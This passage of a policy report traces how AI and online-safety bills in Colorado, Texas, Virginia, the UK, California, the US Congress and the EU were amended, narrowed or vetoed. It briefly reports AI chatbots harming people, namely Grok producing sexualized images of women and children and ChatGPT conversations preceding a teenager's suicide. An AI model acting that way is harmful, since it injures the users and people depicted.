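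If the program rejects older applicants, the 2026 act does not require the company to look for the pattern. The applicants would have to bring a case under existing discrimination law. They would at least know that the company had used software, which they might never have learned if neither act had passed.

The 2026 act is still broader than its predecessor in a few respects. It can cover software that isn't AI, because the definition requires only personal data and computation. The 2024 act protected Colorado residents, while the new one also protects nonresidents when a business in Colorado evaluates their access to an opportunity there. It also includes rules for discrimination lawsuits under existing law. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. The law firm Holland & Knight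 (2026) considers the contract rule important enough that companies should review their agreements with AI suppliers immediately.

Holland & Knight also lists accommodations for health-care companies, insurers and lenders that it describes as absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 act. For insurers, "underdeveloped" is more accurate, because the 2024 act already treated them as compliant if they followed certain state insurance rules. The largest change is probably in health care. Most of the new act doesn't apply to providers and insurers covered by federal health-privacy law, except when they make employment decisions.

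The general-purpose duties did not return in 2026, and the new act contains no catastrophic-risk provision. It mentions foundation models (large models adaptable to many uses) and large language models only to define which spreadsheets are exempt. It also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for important decisions and their use policy prohibits using their output in such decisions. A developer of a general-purpose model can therefore stay outside the law fairly easily.

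The title became narrower too. The 2024 bill concerned "consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems", which left some room for rules on general-purpose models. The 2026 title covers only automated technology in consequential decisions. Under Colorado's rule on titles, a legislator would have had trouble adding a frontier-AI provision to the 2026 bill even with enough votes.

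The state doesn't expect enforcement to take much work. The attorney general's department gets $46,190 for the act's first budget year, on the assumption that the department will need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Texas: from reasonable care to intent

In December 2024, Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed HB 1709 in Texas. Like Colorado's law, it would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and it included impact assessments. After criticism from businesses, Capriglione filed a different bill, HB 149, in March 2025. The legislature passed it, Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

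HB 149 prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to cause particular harms, including unlawful discrimination. Unequal results for a protected group, known as disparate impact, are not enough on their own to prove intent. If the landscaping company were in Texas and its software rejected older applicants without anyone meaning it to, the company would not have violated HB 149, though it might have violated other discrimination laws. The bill has no general duty of care and does not require private companies to write impact assessments.

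A rule that bans only intentional discrimination costs companies little to follow, and an honest company can be fairly sure that it is complying. Such a rule answers many of the objections about cost, vagueness and small firms, but it works poorly against the problem that justified the original bill. Software that learns from past hiring decisions can repeat their bias without anyone intending it, and a company that never has to test its software is unlikely to have documents that would prove intent.

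The law covers a broad range of harms well beyond discrimination, including encouraging self-harm and producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. But it gives companies much lighter everyday obligations than HB 1709 would have.

The sponsor of HB 1709 responded to objections by writing a narrower bill, HB 149, rather than by amending the first. A study that tracked bills by number would record a broad bill that died and an intent-based bill that passed. It would miss the bargaining that connected them, which is what such a study would be meant to measure.

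### Virginia: a veto of the whole framework

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 in February 2025. The bill would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, among other duties. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24.

Youngkin vetoed the Virginia bill, arguing that it would discourage investment and lead to job losses, and that its rigid framework would be especially hard on small companies and startups. He added that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection already covered much of the problem. Polis had raised similar worries about the technology industry, but he signed Colorado's bill and asked for changes, which postponed the dispute.

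It is hard to tell from the veto which provisions a narrower bill could have kept, because Youngkin objected to the general approach, not to one section that legislators could have cut. Virginia governors can return a bill with proposed amendments, so his veto suggests that he did not think small changes would be enough.

### What the three histories can support

Of the three states, only Colorado's successive drafts, compared above, show when general-purpose duties were removed. The Future of Privacy Forum's summaries indicate that Texas's enacted law has no catastrophic-risk provision. We could only establish whether the Texas and Virginia bills ever had general-purpose or catastrophic-risk duties by comparing each draft, so neither state should count as an example of removal or survival.

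The three cases are also not independent. Texas and Virginia legislators knew about Colorado's law and the complaints about it, and many of the same companies and trade groups operate in all three states. One national campaign against this kind of bill could have influenced every outcome. Because all three bills were framed around discrimination, we can't tell from them whether general-purpose duties would have lasted longer in a bill about children.

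Colorado provides some evidence that duties on AI developers are vulnerable when they fall outside a bill's main purpose. The general-purpose duties were fairly light, mostly requiring documentation, yet they lasted only 22 days. Stricter catastrophic-risk duties might attract more opposition, but also supporters who don't care much about copyright policies or summaries of training data.

Removing the general-purpose duties did not protect the rest of the law. Businesses kept objecting to the risk-management programs and impact assessments, which had been in the bill since the first draft to address discrimination. These requirements applied to employers, landlords and lenders as well as AI companies, so the bill would have had many opponents even if it had never mentioned general-purpose models.

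## Bills about minors and deepfakes: the United Kingdom, California and the Take It Down Act

Unlike the discrimination bills, bills about children and intimate images mostly regulate technology companies, and a victim's family often campaigns for them. That could lead legislators to add provisions, discourage them from cutting any, or help the bill pass sooner. None of the laws compared here contains a catastrophic-risk provision, but California's 2026 chatbot law requires companies to assess a product's dangers before releasing it, which is close to what some frontier-AI bills require.

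### The Online Safety Act, from White Paper to law

The UK government's Online Harms White Paper of April 2019 proposed a duty of care for companies that let people share content or contact each other online, enforced by an independent regulator. It listed 23 harms. Some were crimes, such as child sexual abuse, while others, such as disinformation, trolling and advocacy of self-harm, were mostly legal. The plan therefore started broad, although much of the public case for it concerned children. A few months before the paper came out, Ian Russell had begun speaking publicly about his daughter Molly, who died in 2017, aged 14, after viewing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on social media.

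The government published a draft bill in May 2021 and introduced a revised one in March 2022. By the time it became law in October 2023, it had acquired several duties and offenses:

- commercial pornography sites have to check that their users are adults;
- the largest platforms and search engines have to act against fraudulent advertisements;
- sending unwanted images of genitals and encouraging serious self-harm are crimes;
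- senior managers can go to prison for ignoring certain orders about child safety from Ofcom, the regulator;
- coroners investigating a child's death can obtain social media data through Ofcom.

Ministers conceded the prison sentences in January 2023, after nearly 50 Conservative members threatened to rebel.

The bill also shrank. The March 2022 version covered some content that was legal but harmful to adults, and ministers would have named the kinds of content in regulations. The largest platforms would have had to assess the risk from each kind and state in their terms of service how they treated it, but they could have left it all up.

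Critics thought the duty would lead to removals anyway. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, so a platform would have little reason to keep a borderline post of a kind the government had called harmful. Future ministers could also have added to the list without a new act. Supporters pointed out that platforms already removed legal posts under their own rules, and that the duty would at least have made those rules clearer. The duty was lighter than many critics implied, but their worry that ministers could expand the list was reasonable.

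Boris Johnson's resignation in July 2022 stalled the bill. Kemi Badenoch, a candidate to succeed him, said that Parliament should not be legislating for "hurt feelings". In November Michelle Donelan, the responsible minister, dropped the adult duties, arguing that they threatened free speech by creating a category between legal and illegal. The replacement requires the largest platforms to apply their own terms consistently and to give adults tools to filter some content, including posts that promote suicide or self-harm. The change removed the duty to assess risks to adults and left them with weaker protection against the harms themselves.

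Companies still have to protect children from much of the same legal material. The comparison is useful because the bill and the government were the same and only the audience's age differed. The free-speech objection relies on an adult's right to choose what to read, and few members wanted to claim that right for a 13-year-old looking at posts about self-harm.

Molly Russell's case may have helped to keep the children's duties, though hardly anyone was proposing to cut them. But Donelan dropped the adult duties in November 2022, despite Ian Russell's criticism, two months after a coroner found that online content had contributed to Molly's death "in a more than minimal way". The case did lead ministers to widen the bill in 2023, when they added the coroners' power. Molly's inquest had taken almost five years, partly because of delays in getting data from technology companies, and Russell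 and other bereaved parents had campaigned for the power.

### Adding AI chatbots to the British law

The government intended the Act to be future-proof, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. But the Act regulates search services and services where users share content with each other, and stand-alone AI chatbots don't fit neatly into either group, as Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains.

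The UK's changes in 2025 dealt with AI-generated images rather than chatbots. An act passed in June made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. In November the government proposed letting approved testers check whether AI models could produce child sexual abuse material, because such testing risked breaking the law.

The gap in the Act's coverage of chatbots became a political problem in early 2026, after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualized images of women and children. Ofcom investigated the social network X but decided in early February not to investigate xAI, which provides the stand-alone Grok app. CREATe, a research center at the University of Glasgow, attributes that decision to this gap.

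On February 16 the government promised to close the gap by amending the Crime and Policing Bill so that ministers could require chatbots outside the Act to protect users from illegal content, Pinsent Masons reported. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at the firm, warned that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would further complicate a law that was already too prescriptive. In March ministers proposed changes to the Crime and Policing Bill and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*.

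Some members of the House of Lords wanted to go further, and one amendment would have required AI providers to assess whether their systems could generate child abuse material. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* saw no reason for a responsible company to resist it. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that on March 18 the Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, though the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act.

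The Crime and Policing Act became law on April 29. It lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which also describes a new offense of making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) instead describes offenses aimed at AI generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material. Osborne Clarke's description fits better with the government's opposition to the Lords' proposal.

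The Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of notification and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). For chatbots, Parliament widened the range of AI systems that ministers can regulate but left the duties for later. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* predicted that ministers would set these duties in regulations, which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend. Because the ministers' power concerns illegal content, it would be an awkward basis for making frontier developers prepare for a catastrophe.

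The Grok scandal had many victims and no single family at the center of a campaign, yet it widened the law and sped it up. Ministers could act within three months because the Crime and Policing Bill was already well advanced in Parliament and they could easily use it to make the changes.

### SB 243 gains users and loses audits

California's SB 243 started with a narrower purpose, protecting minors from chatbots. *SB 243* (2025), the news organization CalMatters' record of the bill, includes the official summary of each version. The first version would have required operators, the companies offering the chatbots, to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing. It would also have required operators to have regular outside audits and report each year how often they detected suicidal thoughts in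 young users.

Early amendments mostly strengthened the bill. They gave injured people a right to sue, required a protocol for responding to suicidal users, and extended the bill's coverage from minors to users of all ages. They also narrowed the bill from chatbots in general to companion chatbots. A later draft would have required operators to publish a summary of their audits.

The last major round of amendments removed the audits and the rule on unpredictable rewards. Starting in July 2027, operators will instead report how many times they referred users to crisis services. The amendments also added notices that the chatbot isn't human, along with several rules for minors. The final text requires a reminder every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes the requirement as covering all users.

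In a rare explanation of why a provision was removed, TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, wrote in 2026 that the audit requirement was "explicitly removed during the legislative process following industry engagement" about costs and confidential information. The letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). TechNet was arguing against bringing the audits back, so it had a reason to present their removal as a considered decision, but it had no obvious reason to invent the lobbying.

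The bill's former supporters gave a similar account. Two child-safety groups, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, withdrew their support, according to Tech Policy Press' *What tech bills California governor Newsom signed or vetoed in 2025*. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* quotes Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, as saying that industry pressure had left the bill "heavily watered down".

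Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after many conversations about it with ChatGPT. Senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker had introduced SB 243 in January, but the bill gained more public attention after his death, as Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* notes. The attention did not keep the audit requirement in the bill, and its main effect was probably to help the bill pass.

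### Why Newsom vetoed AB 1064

Common Sense Media preferred AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Her first draft would have created a state board to classify AI products for children by risk. Amendments dropped the board and narrowed the bill to companion chatbots. But its strict central rule would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain behavior, including encouraging self-harm or violence and having sexually explicit conversations. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, according to Newsday.

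Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, hours after signing SB 243. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but warned that the bill could unintentionally cause a "total ban on the use of these products by minors". He promised to work with legislators on a new bill that would build on SB 243. Technology companies had argued that AB 1064 would take away useful tools such as AI tutors. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that Common Sense Media blamed the companies' lobbying for the veto.

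The dispute was largely about the word "capable". A chatbot that can discuss almost anything is foreseeably capable of saying something harmful, however good its safeguards, so a cautious company could never be sure of meeting the standard. A supporter might reply that if a company can't rule out its chatbot encouraging self-harm, it shouldn't offer the chatbot to children. But legislators could instead require reasonable measures to prevent the same behavior, so that a company could comply without guaranteeing that its chatbot would never fail.

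### The ballot measure and Adam's Law

A week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. In early 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed another measure, with provisions on risk assessments, audits and age checks. Other child-safety and civil-society groups objected to its content and the process. One of them, Children Now, said the measure had numerous loopholes. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort before the measure reached voters.

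The threat of a ballot measure may still have helped legislators. In April a business coalition opposed Padilla's new bill, SB 1119, unless he amended it. But in its letter, CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the coalition also called the bill "an important step in the right direction" and welcomed the debate's return from the ballot to the Legislature.

SB 1119 began as a bare statement that the Legislature intended to do something about chatbots and children. It grew into a detailed law (CalMatters, 2026), which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). A parallel bill, AB 2023, stopped on August 30, when the Senate moved it to the inactive file at Padilla's request (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026). The legislators who wrote the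 two bills had united behind SB 1119, so this wasn't really a defeat.

| Dimension | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | SB 243 (enacted 2025) | SB 1119 (enacted 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Self-harm, violence, sexual content and others | Suicide and self-harm, sexual content for minors, mistaking a chatbot for a person | Physical, financial, severe psychological, privacy and discrimination harms to children |
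| AI systems | Companion chatbots | Companion chatbots | Companion chatbots, as SB 243 defines them |
| Regulated parties | Companies offering them to minors | All operators | All operators, but most duties apply only if they admit children; carve-outs for some university and workplace uses |
| Duties | No access for minors if harmful behavior is foreseeable | Notices, a suicide protocol and yearly reports | Risk assessment before release, reasonable measures against listed behavior, parental controls, outside audits |
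| Enforcement | Attorney general | Injured people can sue | Public prosecutors; injured children and their parents can sue |

SB 1119 adopted much of AB 1064's list of harmful behavior but replaced the capability standard with a duty to take reasonable measures. It also restored the audits that legislators had cut from SB 243. The veto of AB 1064 therefore weakened the duty attached to these harms but kept the harms out of the law only briefly.

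SB 1119 grew and shrank in its final two months. The version before a committee on July 1 required operators to assess risks and undergo audits every year, and to send the full audit reports to the attorney general. The enacted version requires a risk assessment before operators release a new or substantially modified chatbot. The first audit is generally due by 2029, and further audits are due every two years. The attorney general receives a summary of each audit but can request the full report for cause.

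One late draft added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. The next draft removed it, and the official summary dropped its reference to punitive damages for families. Meanwhile, the list of behavior that operators must try to prevent grew to include expressing romantic interest in a child and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

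Businesses won only some of these arguments. TechNet had complained that SB 243 and the new bill set overlapping rules for minors, and the enacted law deletes SB 243's rules. The business coalition had called psychological harm "nearly impossible to interpret", in the committee's paraphrase, but the definition still includes it.

The pre-release assessments are the part most relevant to frontier AI. From July 2027, an operator must summarize its evaluations of each covered harm, describe its methods and document how it reduces the risks it finds. An operator that relies only on public tests must justify that choice. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes such assessments as a significant extension of chatbot law.

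The committee analysis treats ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots, so the law can apply to frontier developers' products. Legislators and at least one such developer have therefore accepted pre-release assessments and outside audits for harms to children. They might not accept the same duties for catastrophic risk, where a bad result could be a reason not to release a model at all.

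For a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the bill lets operators either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child to a crisis line. Lecher makes this duty sound stronger by reporting that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Operators must notify a parent, where practicable, once they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on the conversations.

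The law is named after Adam Raine. Bauer-Kahan said while promoting the 2026 bills that what happened to him was "not an edge case" (Office of Assemblymember Wicks, 2026). His parents supported the law, and his mother, Maria, attended a signing event (Education Week, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids*, 2026). One section requires operators to keep records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm for at least three years and preserves parents' ability to request a child's data. This section would help a bereaved family find out what happened, much like the British power for coroners, but the drafts don't show who asked for it.

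It is harder to attribute the return of the audits to the Raine case, because Newsom had promised a bill, businesses wanted to avoid a ballot measure, and OpenAI had already accepted audits in its own proposal. As with SB 53, the vote is weak evidence about the final text. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* reports votes of 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, but the July committee analysis already lists a Senate vote of 39 to 0 on an earlier version.

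Other states mostly followed the lighter 2025 laws. Brennen counts 14 chatbot laws enacted in the first half of 2026, eight in Republican-controlled states and six in Democratic-controlled states. Most build on California's SB 243 and New York's similar law, which include warnings and rules on self-harm. Cutting provisions from a bill in one influential state can therefore affect what other states enact.

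### The Take It Down Act joins a crime to a removal duty

The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, stayed much closer to one harm. Its full title mentions only deepfakes, but the text also covers real intimate images. The act criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Congress left victims' right to sue to a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, and wider rights over a person's voice and likeness to another, the NO FAKES Act.

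The criminal part is meant to punish and deter people who post the images, and the removal duty is meant to get the images off the internet. Few people defended publishing intimate images without consent, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups objected that the removal duty could apply to lawful speech.

The crime in the Take It Down Act has limits that the removal duty lacks. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove, among other things, that it isn't a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended or caused harm. A platform that receives a removal request doesn't apply those tests. The Act protects the platform if it removes a lawful image in good faith, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek a large penalty if it fails to remove an unlawful one. A platform with thousands of requests and 48 hours to answer each would have good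 reason to remove almost every image reported to it.

The sponsors, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, said they had written the Act narrowly to protect lawful speech. The removal duty covers only intimate images. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists what a request must include: a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that the person didn't consent, and contact details.

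Supporters also compared the duty to copyright law, under which platforms have removed material on request since 1998. But unlike the Take It Down Act, copyright law gives the person who posted the material a way to contest its removal, and makes people who knowingly file false claims liable for damages.

The removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026, and there is still little public record of enforcement. On May 20, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed victims to a website where they can report platforms that miss the deadline.

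These steps show that the FTC is pursuing platforms that remove too little. Whether platforms remove too much can't be judged from them, because the Act gives people no way to complain when their lawful images are taken down. The critics are right that platforms have an incentive to remove too much, but nobody has measured how much lawful speech is lost as a result. An appeal process would have answered much of the objection, even with the image kept down during the appeal.

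One of the best-known victims was Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate in Texas used AI to make fake nude images of her in 2023. Snapchat took about nine months to remove them, and did so only after Cruz's office intervened. The removal duty responds directly to her experience. Because that duty was in the bill from the start, her case may have shaped the first draft but did not widen a later one.

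The publicity around victims like her did help the bill move quickly. In December 2024 congressional leaders put the bill in a large spending package, but the package collapsed after Trump and Musk attacked it as a whole, and the shorter replacement left the bill out. The sponsors reintroduced it on its own in January 2025. Melania Trump campaigned for it in March, and in April the House passed the Senate's text unchanged by 409 to 2. An amendment creating an appeal process would have sent the bill back to the Senate, so the push for speed also protected the text. Sympathy for victims did not get the much broader Kids Online Safety Act a House vote in 2024, though bereaved parents championed it and the Senate passed it by 91 to 3 that year.

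## The EU AI Act: general-purpose models and systemic risk

The EU passed rules for the most capable AI models as part of the AI Act, a bill about something else. The first draft, from April 2021, had no such rules. The Act that entered into force in August 2024 requires the companies that train those models to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

### A law about uses

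The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) addressed the risks of "specific uses of AI", which it sorted into four levels. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and to set requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight for high-risk uses, such as hiring. Chatbots and some other systems would only have to tell people that they were dealing with AI, and all other systems would face no new requirements.

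This design works well for software with one purpose. A company that sells résumé-screening software knows how customers will use it. But the developer of a large language model may not know that a customer has built a hiring tool on it, and the customer can't inspect how the developer trained the model. Under the 2021 draft, most of the duties would have fallen on the customer.

### General-purpose AI enters before ChatGPT

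The Council's chair rotates among member states every six months, and three successive chairs rewrote this part of the bill. Slovenia's November 2021 draft mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to exempt them, so releasing one would not by itself make it subject to the law. By May 2022, member states were instead discussing a French text that defined such systems and set requirements for them, as reported in Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

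The Czech presidency finished the Council's version of the bill. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) records that the member states' ambassadors agreed on it unanimously on November 18, 2022. That was 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the release can't be why general-purpose AI was added to the bill. Ministers adopted the text on December 6.

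The Council's version still focused on uses. If a general-purpose system might be used for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, in a form the Commission would work out within 18 months of the law's entry into force. A provider could have avoided this by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

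The definition covered software for "generally applicable functions" such as translation and speech recognition, so it would have included some fairly modest products, and nothing in the text singled out the most capable systems.

The German digital-industry association Bitkom was already objecting on November 11, 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* argued that including general-purpose AI "undermines the risk-based approach" and that the law should instead make companies along the supply chain cooperate.

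### What ChatGPT changed

Parliament had not yet settled its own position. Its lead committees had planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023 but did not vote until May. The full Parliament adopted its version on June 14 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Parliament regulated the model itself, whatever anyone used it for. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. The new rules applied to any model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to:

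- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy;
- test the model extensively and involve independent experts in assessing it;
- check its training data for bias and other problems;
- limit its energy use;
- document it for the companies building on it, and register it in an EU database.

Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on and build in safeguards against producing content that breaks EU law.

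Parliament had adopted no earlier position to compare this one with, so it is hard to be sure how much of this ChatGPT caused. The rules on copyright and illegal content respond to problems that chatbots and image generators had made prominent, and the Council's text had no similar rules. ChatGPT's release probably did more to change who would be regulated, and for what, than to put general-purpose AI on the agenda.

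### Three governments propose self-regulation

The two institutions still disagreed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report published by the Inquirer. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing each model. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first. Two start-ups that trained such models, Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, had pressed for lighter rules.

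The governments' main argument, as quoted by TechInformed, was that "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology". This was the principle behind the 2021 draft, and it has some merit. The same model can help one customer write advertisements and another reject loan applications, and only the loan applicants need protection from a biased decision. Testing every model for every possible use would also take a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's.

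The argument is weaker for severe misuse. If a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm comes from what the model can do, not from hiring, lending or any other use on the high-risk list. The developer is the only company in a position to test for that capability before release. Even for ordinary harms, a business that builds on a model may be unable to correct the model's faults.

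France, Germany and Italy needed only one ally to block the whole Act. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four member states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population, and these three have nearly half.

### The compromise and the computation threshold

Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, offered a compromise on November 28. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) describes it as containing "only very limited obligations". Companies could comply by following codes of practice. Some rules would apply to every general-purpose model, and more would apply to models with "systemic risk".

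The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{26}$ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. A model could also qualify through its reach, and the draft presumed that 10,000 registered business users in the EU were enough.

Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, after three days of talks, and lowered the threshold to $10^{25}$. The law firm Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text as it stood six weeks later. In the final Act, the number of business users is only one of the factors the Commission considers when it decides whether to designate a model below the threshold.

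A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is under the threshold. Training it on twice as much text takes $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is over. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, at roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$. It would have been under Spain's original line, which is also the one California later chose, but it is over the final one.

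Training computation is a practical but imperfect measure of danger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can check it without deciding what counts as a dangerous ability. But better training methods produce more capable models from the same computation, so a model below the threshold today may be more capable than one that exceeded it in 2023. As training runs grow, the threshold also covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. The Act partly addresses these problems by letting a developer argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself.

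### The duties in the final Act

*Regulation 2024/1689* is the Act's official name. Articles 53 and 55, which the compliance guide *GPAI models* excerpts, contain most of the duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies building on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
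- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

The required documentation includes the model's architecture, its number of parameters and what the developer designed it to optimize for. Colorado's Senate committee cut these same items from its bill in April 2024. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

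A developer of a model with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave badly;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, a new part of the Commission;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These provisions are partly about catastrophic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights. But the introductory text mentions chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and loss of human control over AI, so a developer that ignored mass-casualty risks would not be complying.

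The table covers only the parts of each version that concern general-purpose AI. The final column also describes the December 2023 deal.

| Dimension | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Same | Adds the environment, democracy and the rule of law | Adds systemic risks |
| AI systems | No separate category | General-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, with stricter rules for systemic risk |
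| Regulated parties | No special rules for developers | Providers that don't exclude high-risk uses | All developers, including open-source ones | All developers, with lighter duties for most open-source ones |
| Duties | None specific to general-purpose AI | Adapted high-risk requirements, with details to follow | Risk reduction, expert assessment, data checks, energy limits, registration | Documentation and copyright; also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for systemic risk |
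| Enforcement | National authorities | National authorities | National authorities, with support from an EU office | The Commission; fines up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Negotiators dropped the Council's plan to apply high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, although Spain's compromise had kept a version of it. From Parliament's position, they cut the energy limits, the registration duty, the compulsory role for independent experts and the safeguards against illegal content. Spain's draft had required evaluations of every general-purpose model, but the final Act requires them only for models with systemic risk.

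France, Germany and Italy got part of what they wanted. Developers can rely on codes of practice to show compliance until official standards exist, as Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* explains. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026, which is close to the three countries' idea of having no penalties at first. But the duties are still legally binding, and a developer that doesn't follow a code must show compliance another way.

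### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill meant to simplify the rules. Its most urgent purpose was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, before the technical standards that companies needed were ready.

The proposal did not change Article 5's list of banned practices. Several political groups in Parliament and several national governments then proposed adding bans on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Parliament adopted its amendments on March 26, 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and by April 8 both Parliament's and the Council's texts included a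 ban on sexualized deepfakes.

That date comes from *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) by AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group that supported the addition. The group argued that existing EU law mainly dealt with how platforms spread such images and national criminal laws dealt with the people who made them, while a ban in the AI Act would reach the companies supplying the tools.

Negotiators failed to reach a deal in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached one on May 7, after nine hours of talks. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links the ban to the scandal over Grok's sexualized images. The Commission's review of the banned practices, which identified the same gap, came out only after the deal, according to a Portuguese government notice, *Comissão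 Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições* (2026).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans companies from supplying AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans supplying systems intended to make child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful activities such as police work and safety testing. The regulation has been in force since July 27, 2026, and the bans have applied since December 2.

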